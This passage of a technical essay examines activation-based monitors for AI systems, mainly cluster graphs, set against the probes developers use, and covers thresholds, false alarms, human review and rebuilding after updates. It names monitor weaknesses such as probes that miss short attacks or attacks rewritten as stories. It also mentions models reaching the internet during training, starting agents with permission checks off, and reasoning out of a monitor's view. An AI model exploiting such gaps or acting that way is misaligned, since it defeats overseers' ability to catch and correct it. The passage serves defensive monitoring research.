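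The choice of first detector matters because a language model has no single confidence score. If the first detector uses the probability of the whole answer, a graph might add information only because it picks out long answers or answers with one very unlikely token. The average and lowest token probabilities would provide that information with less computation.

The last detector is the most attractive for a monitor but probably the weakest for this purpose. It measures unfamiliarity, which led to wrong predictions in the early error predictor that Saeed and colleagues built. A probe can learn which differences in the activations correlate with errors, but it needs examples of errors, and it may learn features of those examples that don't carry over to other questions. Cluster membership falls between the two, because the clusters can come from unlabelled answers and a few labels can then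 be used to estimate each cluster's error rate, as long as the errors concentrate in some of the clusters.

The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues produced with harmless preambles would make a hard test set. An analyst could pair each error with a correct answer that had the same preamble and the same confidence. Output confidence would then score exactly 0.5, and so would a detector that only recognised the preamble. A graph that scored higher on new pairs would be adding information beyond both.

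## Using a cluster graph as a monitor

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Most cluster graphs suit audits, because an auditor can spend a week on one graph, colouring its nodes by error rate, looking through the inputs and rebuilding it with other settings. A live monitor has to score inputs that weren't in the reference set, without knowing the correct answer and often before the user sees the model's answer.

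Mistakes also do less harm in an audit than in a monitor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes language models trained to turn an activation vector into a written description. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The team then checked these findings with other methods. A misleading description would have wasted some of the team's time, whereas a monitor's false alarm may block a harmless request.

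Slow methods are also acceptable in an audit. Liu and colleagues needed 7.24 hours to build a GTDA graph of 1.3 million ImageNet images on a large server. The table lists the time for running the inspected models separately from the time for building the graph.

| Data | Inputs | Lenses | Running the models | Building the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene variants | 23,376 | 4 | 5.2 hours | 3 seconds |
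| Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 16 | 14 minutes | 26 seconds |
| ImageNet, two networks | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 40 minutes | 7.2 hours |

The ImageNet graph has 12 times as many inputs as the X-ray graph but took 1,000 times as long to build. The number of lenses probably explains most of the difference, because GTDA compares the lenses each time it splits a piece. With few classes, building the graph takes almost no time compared with running the model. For a live monitor, the time needed to place one new input matters more than these build times.

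### Choosing a layer and a token

The designer of a monitor first decides which activation vectors to use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Its monitors are probes, not cluster graphs, but they require the same decision. They use activations from one layer in the middle of the model and have to combine the scores of all the tokens in a prompt.

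Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short. The team inserted harmful requests into prompts padded with large amounts of code, and a linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of them. If ten harmful tokens score 1 and 900,000 others score 0, the average is about 0.00001. The team preferred a design that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which missed 3%. Relying on the highest scores can also cause false alarms. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

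A cluster graph built from averaged vectors would probably miss short attacks in the same way. The monitor could instead place every window of tokens in the graph and score the prompt by its worst node, but then a long prompt has many chances to cause a false alarm. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows has a 59% chance of triggering the monitor.

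### Placing a new input

With k-means, the monitor places an input by measuring the distance from its vector to every cluster centre and picking the closest. With 250 centres and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes about a million multiplications per token. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process the same token, so the monitor adds less than 0.02% to the computation.

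Mapper is harder to use because its nodes, in Babus and Nasrin's formal definition, exist only for the inputs used to build the graph. DBSCAN, a common choice of clustering algorithm, doesn't produce centres. It links close neighbours into chains, so a new input can change the existing clusters. Suppose an interval contains inputs at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and DBSCAN links any two that are at most 1.5 apart, which gives two clusters. A new input at 3 is close enough to both 2 and 4 that running the algorithm again would merge everything into one cluster, and the node whose error rate the monitor would need would no longer exist.

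The practical solution is to freeze the graph:

1. Compute the new input's lens value and find the interval it falls in.
2. Find the nearest reference input in that interval.
3. Assign the new input to that reference input's node.
4. If the nearest reference input is too far away, or the lens value is outside every interval, report the input as unfamiliar.

An input in the overlap between two intervals belongs to two nodes, so the designer has to choose between averaging their scores and using the worse one. The lens must also be computable without labels, as output confidence is. GTDA is harder to use as a monitor because its smoothing step makes an input's lens values depend on its neighbours.

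This procedure can be slow. Searching 1.3 million reference vectors takes about 5,000 times as many distance calculations as comparing an input with 250 centres, although the interval narrows the search and approximate methods can skip most of it. Using each node's average vector as a centre would be faster, but the average of a ring-shaped node lies in the hole, where there are no inputs.

Freezing the graph also makes it less important. If each new input is assigned to the node of its nearest reference input, the monitor is a nearest-neighbour search that looks up the record of a whole group instead of one neighbour's label. The group's record is more reliable if the group is coherent, but the edges have no effect unless the score uses them.

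### From a position to an alarm

The node's error rate on labelled reference inputs is an obvious score, but small nodes often have extreme rates by chance. A standard remedy is to pull each rate towards the base rate:

$$s = \frac{e + m\,r}{n + m}.$$

Here the node has $e$ errors among $n$ inputs, $r$ is the base error rate, and $m$ sets how strongly the score is pulled toward $r$. With $r$ = 2% and $m$ = 50, a node with one error among five inputs scores 3.6%, while a node with ten errors among 50 scores 11%, although both have a raw error rate of 20%. The monitor should then combine this score with output confidence.

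The alarm threshold should come from data not used to build the graph or measure its error rates. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The last weight was the largest because almost everything a real monitor receives is ordinary traffic. They then measured their preferred probe's errors on test prompts that differed in kind from the validation prompts.

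| Test prompts | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests, very long | False alarm | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | Missed | 3.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Missed | 26.3% |
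| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% |

All these false-alarm rates came from the same threshold, so a single rate means little without a description of the traffic. A cluster graph could show which rate applies, because harmless security questions and coding requests may land in different nodes. With enough data, the designer could then set a separate threshold for each group of nodes.

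Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If none of $n$ harmless inputs causes an alarm, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the designer needs 30,000 harmless inputs with no alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad inputs and 1% of good ones. In a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

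These numbers are realistic. Kramár and colleagues' false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are close to 1%, and Anthropic reports a similar frequency of misbehaviour. Its internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught certain kinds, such as starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. (The true rate could be higher, since monitoring counts only what it catches.)

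Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even at 100% detection there would be 100 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones, so about half of all alarms would be real. Reaching that rate is much harder than one would expect from the AUROC scores of most cluster graphs, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a rate this low requires an extreme one.

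The usual way to lower a monitor's error is to add a second, slower check. Kramár and colleagues' system uses a probe's score when it is very high or very low and sends the remaining inputs to a language model. Sending 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide. At that rate, a million inputs would require 80,000 calls to the language model. A second check is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a cluster graph is followed by a probe on the same layer, the probe might well repeat the graph's mistakes.

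### Who reads the alarms

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review. Automatic blocking at a 1% false-alarm rate would refuse one in every hundred ordinary requests, so a monitor with that rate should send its alarms to human review.

OpenAI's internal system does this in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order as activation probes, a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI deliberately accepts false alarms from the probes so that they miss less (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*), and it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next stage. In September 2026, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person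 began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). Those times reflect the whole system, so they aren't evidence for the probes in particular.

The random sample is a sensible precaution because a monitor's alarms don't show what it missed. The sample is more likely to reveal large gaps than small ones. In the example above, the monitor misses five bad inputs in a million, and a 5% sample has only a 23% chance of including any of them.

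### Grouping alarms for review

A cluster graph could reduce the number of alarms a reviewer has to read, even if a different monitor raises them. Suppose the 10,094 alarms fall into 200 nodes of about 50 each. A reviewer who reads five from each node reads about 1,000 alarms. If the 95 real alarms are concentrated in three nodes, they make up over 60% of each, so the reviewer will almost certainly find at least one in each of those nodes and can then read the rest of that node. If the real alarms are spread evenly over all 200 nodes, the reviewer will find only about ten and would miss the other 85 by dismissing the unread alarms. Grouping therefore works for repeated misbehaviour of one kind but is risky for isolated cases.

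The chest X-rays come closest to testing this. Flagging labels with GTDA found nearly twice as many wrong ones as random checking would have, but that result came from spreading labels through the graph, not from reviewing one group at a time. Of the 222 wrong labels that experts identified, 99 were in 24 components with at least three each, and the other 123 were spread over 95 components with only one or two each. A reviewer who worked through the 24 worst components would have found fewer than half of the 222, and would first have had to know which components those were. But the experts checked only 810 of the 112,120 images, so some components with one known wrong label may contain many more.

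Reviewers may also misjudge a group, as the students in Johnson and colleagues' study often did. An analyst who dismisses a whole node after seeing five harmless examples could make a similar mistake, with worse consequences. A fair trial would give two teams the same alarms, in random order for one team and grouped by node for the other, and count how many real cases each team finds per hour.

### Rebuilding the graph after an update

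Retraining changes a model's activations, so the old cluster centres and nodes no longer apply. Someone has to run the reference set through the new model and build a new graph. Its nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so reviewers' notes on the old node 17 may not describe the new node 17.

Shared inputs make it possible to match the two graphs. Each reference input has a place in both, and the Jaccard similarity measures how far an old node $A$ and a new node $B$ have the same members:

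$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the old node has 40 inputs, the new one has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. But if an old node of 100 inputs splits cleanly into two new nodes of 50, each new node also has a similarity of 0.5 with the old one. Matching nodes only in pairs by this similarity therefore can't distinguish a mediocre match from a clean split.

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, match regions instead of single nodes. Their tool builds two Mapper graphs from the same inputs with the same settings, then adds an edge between an old node and a new one whenever they share an input. A clustering algorithm divides this combined graph into tightly connected groups, and each group pairs a region of the old graph with a region of the new one. The tool then labels the pair according to how its connected parts correspond:

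| Pattern | What happened to the region | What a monitor's operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | It stayed together | Keep the notes and measure the error rate again |
| Fan-out | It split into several | Measure each part separately |
| Fan-in | Several regions merged | Check whether a bad region is now mixed with good ones |
| Crossing | Several regions exchanged members | Treat the new regions as unknown |
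| Vanishing or appearance | It exists in only one graph | Find out where its inputs went |

The last column is a suggestion for monitoring, whereas Yan and colleagues designed the tool for comparing models by eye. A region could vanish even though both graphs use the same inputs, because DBSCAN discards isolated points. Fan-in needs particular care because a node with a 60% error rate can merge into a larger one with a 5% rate, which hides the errors.

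The team tried the tool on BERT-Base, comparing the model's last layer after two and six rounds of fine-tuning. The data contained 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, labelled by their role in a sentence, such as place or time. The later graph separated the roles more clearly. With the default settings, the tool found 78 pairs of regions. It also split one component of the earlier graph into seven, but these became one again when the team gave more weight to the earlier graph's edges. The pattern an operator sees therefore depends on the matching settings as well as the model, and the graph itself depends on intervals and overlap.

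Most of the one-to-one regions had high accuracy at both stages, which is encouraging but not very useful for a monitor, whose operator cares most about regions with many errors. Yan and colleagues compared two stages of a single training run, and a model retrained from a different random start may be harder to match. The operator could estimate how much of the change is noise by building two graphs of the old model with slightly different settings and matching them with each other. If these produce as many splits and mergers as the update did, the operator can't learn much about the update from its splits and mergers.

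Even a perfect match between groups from before and after the update shows only that they are the same group. The update may have fixed errors in that group or introduced new ones, so its error rate and the alarm threshold need to be measured again.

### Which activation monitors developers use

Most of the activation monitors that large developers have described publicly are probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a linear probe on one layer as the standard starting point. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini against cyber misuse. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's probes for misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use all the model's layers and cover both the request and the answer. OpenAI uses probes to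 detect misaligned behaviour by its own models.

Anthropic also describes other kinds of monitoring. A 2026 Anthropic system card lists large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts as part of its analysis of the model's internals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists classifiers that block actions and automated monitoring after the fact, in which other models review transcripts, as Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) explains. None of these descriptions mentions clusters or graphs of activations. There is no public sign of such a graph in live use, though developers don't publish everything they run, so one could exist internally.

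Probes are more practical than cluster graphs because they take very little compute, produce a single score, and learn directly from examples of the behaviour a developer wants to catch. A cluster graph needs more upkeep and usually discards information that a probe can use, but it may work better on behaviour for which nobody has examples yet. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes catch unknown forms of misalignment, so it also reviews the random 5% (Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026)).

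Interest in internal signals is growing because other signals are getting weaker. Developers typically monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, which left no reasoning for a monitor to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models' limit was about six minutes (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

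The working must still pass through the model's activations, but it isn't necessarily easy to detect there. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, calls methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. Linear probes are only starting to enter production, and more advanced methods remain experimental. AISI also says that future models may lack human-interpretable internal representations. Without them, the nodes of a cluster graph would be harder to name.

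For now, a cluster graph could most easily be used in such a system to select unflagged activity for review. A random sample of 1,000 inputs contains, on average, one from a node that receives 0.1% of the traffic. Taking five inputs from each of 200 nodes also gives reviewers 1,000 inputs, but guarantees five from that node if it has received at least five. Reviewers would therefore find an unknown kind of misbehaviour sooner if it forms a small node of its own, though a random sample would work just as well if it is scattered among ordinary inputs. The developer could test both methods on past incidents before relying on either.
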